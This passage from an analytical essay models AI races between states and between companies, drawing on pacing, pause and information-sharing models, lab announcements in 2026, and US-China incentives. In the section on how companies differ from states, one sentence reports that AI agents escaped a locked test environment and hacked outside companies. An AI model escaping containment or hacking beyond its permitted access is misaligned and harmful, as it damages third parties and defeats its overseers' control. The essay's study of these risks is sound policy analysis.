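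### A leader that pauses while the laggard races

A government may find it easier to choose between two policies than to pick an exact safety level. In the model by Roussel and colleagues described earlier, a state either races, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses and can still win without that risk. The earlier results were for evenly matched states, but the model also covers races in which one state leads.

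As before, a state values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e. It values a disaster at −C. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is worth nothing to the state, but a disaster can still be much worse. The stag hunt example with a disaster worth −9 corresponds to e = 1 and C = 4 on this scale.

The chance of winning depends on the leader's advantage and on how uncertain the technology is. With uncertainty at 0.1, if only one of two equal states races, it wins 82 percent of the time. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 wins 88 percent of the time if both states make the same choice, and 62 percent if only the laggard races.

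Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. With these figures, their formulas reduce to two tests. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C > 5.18eq − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C > 19.73eq − 1

Applying both tests to both states, with e at 1, gives four possible outcomes.

| Cost of disaster (C) | Two level states | One state leads by 0.2 |
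|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Trust decides | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Trust decides | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the range where pausing depends on trust, the game is a stag hunt. A lead of more than about 0.13 eliminates this range. The leader is then so likely to win that it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard only has to decide whether its small chance of overtaking is worth the danger. If C is 4, two evenly matched states pause only if they trust each other, but if one leads by 0.2, both pause without any trust.

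A lead can also prevent a joint pause. If C is 3, evenly matched states could pause together, but a laggard that is 0.2 behind races regardless. This outcome is still much safer than a race between both states, because the laggard wins 38 percent of the time and then has a 15 percent risk of disaster, for a total risk of under 6 percent.

Lower hostility and more uncertainty both make pausing easier, as in the earlier models. When the states are level, cutting hostility, e, to 0.5 moves the trust range from 1.6–8.9 to 0.3–3.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead moves it to 0.8–2.2, because a head start from racing is less likely to decide the result.

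In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay for KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, Roussel's group infer from current investment and rhetoric that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. They may be right, but racing alone is weak evidence for this. Two evenly matched states that put C between 1.6 and 8.9 might also race, only because they distrust each other.

### What the 15 percent does

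In this model, the 15 percent is the risk that a racing state takes if it wins, and it also determines how much speed the state gains by racing. A state that accepts a 30 percent risk gets twice the boost of one that accepts 15 percent. The expert surveys behind the 15 percent figure don't cover how much time precautions take.

Separating the two roles changes the results a great deal. The last column below extends their model by changing only the risk and keeping the speed gain at its original level. Both columns assume that the states are level and that e is 1.

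| Risk if a racing state wins | Range of C where trust decides, original model | Same range with the speed gain fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 to 5.2 | 6.8 to 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 to 8.9 | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| 25% | 0.8 to 15.8 | 0.6 to 4.2 |
| 75% | 0 to 300 | None, because both pause at any C |

In the original model, greater danger can make a state less willing to pause against a racing rival, because it also makes that rival much faster. If the speed gain is held fixed, greater danger always favors pausing. Judging whether a pause is realistic therefore requires estimating both the risk and how much speed a state gains by skipping precautions.

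The risk could also be far from 15 percent. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses scenarios in which development at full speed has a 25 or 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The higher figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Both figures are judgments too, but they concern racing at full speed, which is closer to what the model requires.

### A lead can shrink

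Roussel and colleagues model each state as choosing only once, so a leader that pauses keeps its lead. They acknowledge that a real race would involve a series of choices. If C is 2, a leader that is 0.2 ahead pauses while the laggard races, but under their formulas the leader would race again if its lead fell below about 0.17.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how such a lead disappears. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Gan also takes the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project. For the model to match that figure, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress has to come from ideas that spread from the leader. That help fades as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than six months.

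In this model, a leader that caps the risk it takes each month lowers its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader late in the race, so the follower can catch up when both have very powerful systems.

Repeated choices can also help, since a state that stops may persuade its rival to stop. But Fudenberg and Koh found that even when two firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never stop earlier than a monopolist would. Some of the danger would therefore remain without a rival, because development itself is profitable.

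### More rivals and more dangerous systems

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams always increases the risk when every team knows all the capabilities. The same is true when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and m is below e times the number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability, the effect can reverse. With e at 0.5 and m at 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one.

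Later models give more reasons to worry about having more competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it achieves artificial general intelligence. In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The figure for three is an assumption, so the rise in risk is more informative than the exact percentages.

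The models by Armstrong and by Roussel count only the winner's precautions, which leaves out accidents at losing labs. Gan's model, by contrast, includes a hazard from every lab. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's care affect the outcome too, both sides became less careful, because part of the benefit of a state's precautions goes to its rival if the rival wins. If both sides' precautions count equally and e is 0.9, two states that know nothing about their capabilities take 45 percent less care than if only the winner's counted, provided they were not already taking every precaution.

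In the earlier example with a dangerous second system, a player could prevent the second accident by staying out of the race. Here, both states are already building, and each can leave some of the work of preventing a disaster to the other.

Competitors may also use better safety methods to go faster. In Gan's main scenario, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. But they respond by raising the share of their computing power devoted to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

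### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

Stafford and Trager (2022) show in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader worried about a reckless laggard can sometimes do better by sharing some of its discoveries than by trying to increase its lead. The laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other technical advances. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

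Paying the laggard to stop its research might not work, because the laggard would fall further behind, and once it was no longer a threat, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race should the leader break its promise. Stafford and Trager found that such a deal can hold even without perfect monitoring.

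When the prize is large, they found that a sharing deal requires a gap between the two that is neither too small nor too large. A separate example shows why. Suppose e is 0.5 and a disaster is worth 0. The risk of disaster is 10 percent if only the leader builds and 12 percent if both race. The leader can share a package of discoveries that lowers its own payoff by 0.15 and raises the laggard's by 0.15. Sharing leaves the leader with 0.75 and the laggard with 0.6. The leader prefers this to a race only if the laggard has at least a 30 percent chance of winning, and the laggard accepts only if its chance is no more than about 36 percent. With a package of this size, the leader would therefore rather race than share if the laggard is far behind, and the laggard would rather race if it is close. Adjusting the size of the package to the gap would make more deals possible.

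Sharing also has a downside if the deal fails. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when e is 1, the risk would rise from 70 to 90 percent if sharing reduced a leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 and the two then raced with full knowledge of each other's capabilities.

Complete sharing would remove that problem, because there would be no lead to compete for. In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. With three labs, the last stage of development would take 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent. But a lab that delayed publication or kept some research private would regain an advantage. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of this calculation, could also use whatever the labs published.

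## Competition between AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI compete under the same laws and hire from the same pool of researchers, whereas governments racing for superintelligence have no authority above them and can't recruit each other's military leaders. These differences affect what a company gains by racing and what could persuade it to slow down.

### How companies differ from states

A market can grow, so one company's sales need not come at another's expense. OpenAI and Anthropic can both earn more next year than this year, whereas the United States and China can't each hold a decisive advantage over the other.

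A government can also enforce rules on companies by inspecting them, fining them or stopping a training run. In his September essay, Amodei compares the outside evaluators he wants working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. But rivals that agree among themselves to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, and Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

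Companies cannot lawfully attack one another, which rules out the threats of sabotage that states might make, but they can still do damage by accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

Staff and ideas move between companies more easily than between rival governments. In his second essay, Amodei explains how Anthropic uses this to spread safety practices. When recruits join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious incentive to tell this story, but the mechanism is plausible, because researchers are less likely to join a company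 they consider reckless.

### Growth and market share

Rivalry between AI companies would be zero-sum if they were dividing a fixed amount of revenue, but recent evidence suggests that the market is growing. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure deserves some skepticism because it comes from a company preparing to sell shares. But even 1 percent of it would be $300 billion, nearly three times US private investment in AI in 2024.

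Karpf also writes that Anthropic is beating OpenAI at its own game, so the companies do take business from each other. Total revenue figures can't show how much of one company's growth comes from new demand and how much from its rival's customers.

A growing market means the race isn't zero-sum, but it can make restraint harder. In a fixed market, as in the earlier zero-sum example, even a small danger would give both companies a reason to slow down together. If the market grows as AI improves, slowing down together costs them both money.

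### A race against a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a law requiring it. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stopped could not restart, and existing systems were safe. In the new model, companies can stop and restart at any time, and existing systems can remain dangerous during a pause.

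The model works as follows:

- Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1.
- There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the safety level. Once it goes past that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard, or rate of risk, may rise as the gap widens.
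- A company's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate b. Because a is greater than b, both companies earn more if they advance together.

Suppose a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5. If two evenly matched companies race for one unit of time, each company's profit grows by a factor of about 2.7, compared with about 1.6 if both advance only as fast as safety does.

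We can find the point where pacing becomes worthwhile by comparing growth rates. Assume that the hazard is a constant, h, whenever the leading capability is past the safety level. Companies that race together expect profits to grow at a − b, less the hazard h. Companies that pace together grow at g(a − b) with no hazard. Both prefer to pace if h is greater than

(1 − g)(a − b)

Now suppose that one company is slightly ahead, exactly at the safety level, and its rival will race whatever it does. By slowing to speed g, the leader avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but gives up (1 − g)a of growth. The rival doesn't slow down in return, so the leader gets no relief from competition. It therefore gains by slowing down alone only if h is greater than

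(1 − g)a

These are the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. Where the risk rises with distance, they use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which endless racing from the safety level would be worth as much as it is under the rising risk.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Racing. The companies can't sustain pacing. |
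| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pacing. Both racing in every situation is not an equilibrium. |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone if the other is determined to race. The range is (1 − g)b wide, so it is wider when the companies take more business from each other. If b were 0, a rival's speed would not affect a company's sales, and the two cutoffs would be the same.

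These cutoffs can represent very high risks. If the unit of time is a year, a constant hazard of 0.5 gives a 39 percent chance of disaster within the year, and a hazard of 1 gives a 63 percent chance. Companies that could nearly triple their profits in a year would therefore race at any yearly risk below 39 percent. If racing together raised profits by only 20 percent a year, the lower cutoff would be a yearly risk of just under 9 percent. A slower-growing AI industry would therefore be easier to restrain, at least by appealing to its own interests.

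Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also gave some weight to harm to others. Staff pressure could have a similar effect. If a company that raced lost enough researchers to lower *a* from 2 to 1.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.9.

Faster safety research also helps. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies that keep pace with safety give up much less growth. This result is more encouraging than the one in Gan's model, where labs used part of any improvement in safety research to go faster. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also speed up when g rises, but the extra speed adds no risk if they stay at the safety level.

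### When a leader should slow down

In the pacing equilibrium, the company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then it waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. When the companies are level with each other and with safety, both pace. The leader therefore has to give up its lead to get a safer race.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the leader's choice with an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the safety level and its rival is 0.1 behind. They measure each option's value relative to the leader's current profit, with future profits heavily discounted. The leader gets 0.345 if both companies race from the start, and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up but the rival then keeps racing. By the same formulas, the leader gets 0.370 if the rival instead starts pacing once they are level.

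Suppose the leader is unsure what the rival will do when it catches up. At these values, slowing down is better than racing if the leader thinks the chance that the rival will pace is above 17 percent. If the effective hazard were 0.75, that chance would have to be above 69 percent. If the hazard were 0.6, the leader would rather race even if it were certain that the rival would pace, because it would lose more by giving up its lead than it would gain in safety.

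Delay also makes cooperation harder. Once AI has passed the safety level, a pause immediately stops profits from growing but removes the danger only when safety has caught up. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and the same discounting, two evenly matched companies would stop only if safety could catch up within about 0.085 units of time, or about a month if the unit is a year. Otherwise they would keep racing, even though they would have been willing to pace earlier. More patient companies would wait longer for safety to catch up.

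### The threat to race again

If two AI companies can see each other's progress, each can promise to go slowly as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other speeds up. This is a form of deterrence, but the punishment is only a return to ordinary competition, which is legal and doesn't require attacking a data center.

The threat to race if a rival does is credible in the middle range because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. At a constant hazard of 0.75, for example, two companies tied at the safety level get 0.4 each if both pace and 0.364 each if both race. A company that speeds up knows its rival will immediately do the same, so its payoff would fall from 0.4 to 0.364. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both companies always prefer pacing together to racing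 together.

But carrying out the threat puts everyone at risk. The punishment adds a second racing company, whereas successful sabotage under MAIM stops the dangerous project. If one company starts racing by mistake, or its rival wrongly believes that it has, the agreed response is to race until there is a disaster. A more forgiving response might be safer, but it would give a cheater more time to get ahead.

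### Progress that rivals cannot see

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the capability is unknown to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A company that secretly races throughout the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond and keeps that lead afterwards.

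The next table applies their formulas to the same example, with a constant hazard. Pacing together is worth 0.4 in every row.

| Hazard | Value of racing together | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.444 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | Any |

If time is measured in years, companies facing a hazard of 0.75 could keep pacing with a lag of about three months, but not with one of six months. With any lag, racing together is also an equilibrium, even at the hazard of 1.5. More openness can therefore make pacing possible, but does not guarantee it.

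The lag is fixed in the model, but real companies could shorten it by publishing their internal results or letting outsiders examine them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff from METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators with access like an employee's and called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. By late November, the company had begun working with them.

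Evaluators inside a company can see progress that a rival looking only at released products would miss. But the details that would most reassure that rival may also help it compete.

In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. In the model, faster research makes pacing harder. If the top speed of capability research doubles from 1 to 2 while safety still advances at 0.5, the gap between racing and pacing grows from 0.5 to 1.5, so the hazard needed before the companies would pace also triples. Three months of secret racing would produce three times the lead. Faster progress could also raise the danger, which would make pacing easier.

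### What the companies did in 2026

On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed in 2023 that developers stop together when tests found dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought labs should pause in such a case.

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on July 28, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. By September the letter had 1,386 signatures. The letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but it describes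 intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

Amodei did ask for that in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This shows that their leaders were willing to say they preferred joint restraint, but a company planning to race would also have reason to say so. The same is true of the January interview in which Hassabis and Amodei said they would favor a pause.

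Anthropic's actions in November are better evidence, because it may lose something by taking them. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the model of the race, a leader might do this if it thought its rivals would respond by pacing too. But the steps are small. The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, which is consistent with a company that is willing to slow down only a little on its own.

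On the same day, November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Raising the limits as safety improves is similar to Fudenberg and Koh's idea of pacing, though the proposal doesn't depend on a threat to race.

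These events fit the model's middle range of danger better than its low or high range. If the companies believed the danger was very low, they would have little reason to want limits that also bound them. If they believed it was very high, we would expect the leader to slow down much more without waiting for the others. But the model has only two companies, and both care only about profit. Some people running the real companies may care about human survival for its own sake, and some may want only the good publicity.

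A law could make pacing possible even when the companies see little danger. At a hazard of 0.25, they can't sustain it on their own. If one company obeyed the law whatever happened, a rival that broke it and raced would be worth 0.571 instead of 0.4. To deter this, the penalty would have to equal about 43 percent of the value of a company that obeyed. An official who could halt a training run might therefore be more effective than one who could only impose modest fines.

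### What would the companies measure?

The companies also need a way to tell whether a rival has crossed a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, which tends to be lower in more capable models. The companies could adopt the same limits, and each could promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. A company could make this promise alone, which might avoid some of the legal problems of an agreement between competitors.

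Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, OpenAI gave up some secrecy to shorten the lag. Anthropic responded in kind on December 4, when Kaplan published the company's results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures.

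Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. Developers measure it after a model's first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write code and solve problems, but perplexity doesn't capture those gains. Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

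Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. At fixed perplexity, open-weight models improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true at the leading labs, a cap would at most about halve the speed of progress.

In the example, that would lower the top speed from 1 to about 0.52, only slightly above safety's 0.5. At the upper end of Ivanov's range, the gap between AI and safety would still grow at half the original rate. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate would apply to the leading labs, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into other methods. A limit on perplexity would therefore need to be combined with other tests.

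### Who benefits from a slower race?

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its advantage. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning set the pace. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

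A rule can benefit the public even if a company would profit from it. In the middle range of the model, both companies earn more by pacing, and the public is safer too. A more useful test than profit is whether the rule protects the leader's position more than safety requires.

In the example with a lead of 0.1, the leader is at the safety level, so there is no danger if it slows down. Under the pacing equilibrium, the follower may race until it catches up, whereas the leader would keep its lead under a rule that slowed both companies immediately. This calculation compares the equilibrium with the rule, with each company's value measured relative to its own current profit.

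| | Follower may catch up | Both slow down at once |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the leader | 0.370 | 0.400 |
| Value to the follower | 0.469 | 0.400 |
| Chance of disaster | 0 | 0 |

Slowing both companies at once makes the leader 8 percent better off and the follower 15 percent worse off, with no gain in safety. Amodei gives critics some support in his September essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leader is more likely to accept a plan that preserves its position, so a plan may have to do that to be adopted, but the follower then has a legitimate complaint.

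The fixed costs of evaluators and audits can also favor large firms. If they come to $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on them, and one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends only on the most capable system, which is an argument for exempting companies far behind the frontier until they get close. The exemption would be harder to defend for dangers that less capable models can also create, such as help with cyberattacks.

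Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of its November plan, so investors did not seem to regard the plan as a sacrifice. They may have expected a law to protect the company, or they may have thought that caution would help it keep customers and staff, but one morning's trading is too little evidence to determine which.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

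OpenAI's 2018 charter says that, to end a dangerous race, the company will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

The clause doesn't require the other project to be safer than OpenAI. If each project had a 10 percent chance of losing control and competition added 5 percentage points, OpenAI would reduce the risk from 15 percent to 10 percent by no longer competing. Someone who didn't care which project won would therefore have good reason to keep the promise.

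But OpenAI should stand aside only if it cares very little who wins. Suppose it values its own safe win at 1 and has an even chance of finishing first. By the calculation used earlier for entering a race, it would have to value the other project's safe win at more than about 0.89. A researcher who wants AI to go well might meet that condition, but a shareholder with no stake in the other project would not, unless the deal included a share of the profits.

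The promise also depends on OpenAI alone judging whether a rival has good enough values, takes enough care and is close enough to success. If each company believes it is the more careful one, as many of their leaders suggest, each could sincerely make the same promise and wait for the other to stand aside. A rival may also keep its progress secret, so OpenAI might not know that the conditions for keeping its promise had been met.

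Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race in September 2026, but OpenAI has continued to compete. This doesn't clearly break its promise, since OpenAI could argue that Anthropic was not close enough to AGI or did not meet the other conditions. Because the promise leaves so much room for interpretation, it gives rivals little assurance.

In OpenAI's November 30 proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The charter's remedy would give more power to one project, whereas shared limits would let several companies continue under the same restrictions. The companies would have to agree on what to measure and let others check the results, even if they disagreed about which of them deserved to win.

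## The United States and China

No authority can hold the United States and China to the same limits, as a government can with companies that distrust one another. Whether the two countries can hold back therefore depends on what each wants from AI and what it believes about the other. There is stronger public evidence that a few American companies are trying to build superintelligence than that either government is, although people who favor racing usually assume that both governments are.

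### What the two governments want

The Trump administration declared at the start of its 2025 AI Action Plan that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that officials mainly meant market dominance. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

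The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a race more clearly in 2024, when it recommended a program to acquire AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that it has not consistently tried to race. Trump and Bessent have since spoken as if everything depended on winning, without explaining what winning would mean.

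Chinese documents emphasize using AI more than reaching any particular level of capability. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but commits China only to "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

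The two governments also disagree in public about international rules. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025 at which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China's position doesn't prove that it is more worried about the danger, because a country that is behind has reason to favor rules that would restrain the leader.

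### What the money and chips suggest

A government with a secret superintelligence project would be very unlikely to announce it in a five-year plan. Spending and computing power are better evidence, because a government can hide its intentions more easily than it can hide a large project.

Zhipu, one of the Chinese developers that openly want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a state project on this scale would need. Alibaba's much larger investment plan shows that some Chinese companies are spending heavily, but it is not a national program.

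The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site. The estimate doesn't cover either country's total capacity, and it leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, given a gap that large, China is probably not close to overtaking the United States by building bigger data centers.

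It is less clear whether China is holding back by choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that Chinese labs have too few chips and too little capital to bet everything on scale. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that scale is enough. Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. China might start racing once it had enough chips if the shortage is the main reason for its restraint, but more chips might change little if the main reason is a different view of the technology.

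Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind in doing so (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is slight evidence against a Chinese sprint, since a government that believed the next two years would decide everything would probably buy every chip it could. But the H200 is only Nvidia's second-tier chip, and Beijing may not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

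### Who promoted the race story

American companies have warned of a Chinese lead for almost a decade, often while asking for government money or arguing against limits on innovation. In 2017, the year China announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

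Transformer gives later examples. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold its services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". He later co-authored the MAIM proposal.

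The warnings could still be right, but little independent evidence supports them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so his conclusion and the article are not independent.

People have used the story of an AI race to support opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while Nvidia and Sacks have argued that America wins by selling its technology abroad. Both sides could agree that there was a race and still disagree about policy because they defined winning differently.

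The story of an AI race could also become self-fulfilling. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the opening line of the Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the story becomes widely accepted, China may feel compelled to race even if it isn't racing now.

### What we know about the payoffs

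The payoffs depend on four judgments by each government, and the public record covers some better than others. For example, neither Trump nor Xi has given a probability that AI will threaten humanity, though *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed such fears and that Xi has said AI must develop under human control.

| Judgment | Known | Inferred | Unknown |
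|---|---|---|---|
| How decisive would a lead be? | American leaders speak of winning as decisive. Chinese plans treat AI as a general-purpose technology. | China puts less value on arriving first. | What either government's secret assessments conclude |
| How likely is loss of control? | Trump plays down the danger. Xi calls for human control, and a party journal has warned of extinction. | Beijing takes the danger somewhat more seriously. | Any official estimate |
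| How bad would the rival's win be? | Bessent has said there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins. | American hostility is high, at least in public. | How Beijing rates a safe American win |
| Could it see the other cheat? | Satellites can see large data centers. | Either side would notice a huge new site more easily than a better algorithm. | How soon it would notice, and how sure it would be |

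The least certain entries matter most. Chinese leaders have little reason to gamble on overtaking the United States if they think a safe American superintelligence would be tolerable, but they might accept a great deal of risk if they think it would end the party's rule.

### The leader and the follower may be in different games

Papenhausen's model gave the two sides equal chances of winning. We can represent an American lead by giving the United States an 80 percent chance of winning if both countries race. As before, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, and a country that stops while the other races always loses. The type of game each country faces then depends on the chance of disaster, and the two can face different games.

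| Chance of disaster | For the United States | For China |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Zero-sum contest | Zero-sum contest |
| 5% | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | Stag hunt, needing 73% trust | Stag hunt, needing 40% trust |

With a 5 percent risk, the United States expects a payoff of 0.12 from a joint race and 0 from a joint pause. China expects −1.02 from the same race and would much prefer the pause. The United States would therefore gain nothing from a treaty that stopped both countries unless the treaty included compensation or American officials raised their estimate of the danger above about 6 percent.

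With a 15 percent risk, both countries would rather pause together, but the United States needs more assurance that China will pause too, because stopping alone would mean giving up an 80 percent chance of winning, compared with 20 percent for China. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a leader and a laggard, however, the leader was more willing to hold back, because it could proceed carefully and still finish first. An American lead may therefore make Washington easier to persuade to slow down but harder to persuade to stop.

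Now suppose that China wouldn't race no matter what the United States did. An American government that saw a 15 percent risk would do best to stop, since racing alone is worth −0.5. But it would race if it thought there was more than about a 27 percent chance that China was racing too. A mistake about Chinese aims would be enough to start a one-sided race that the United States would regret.

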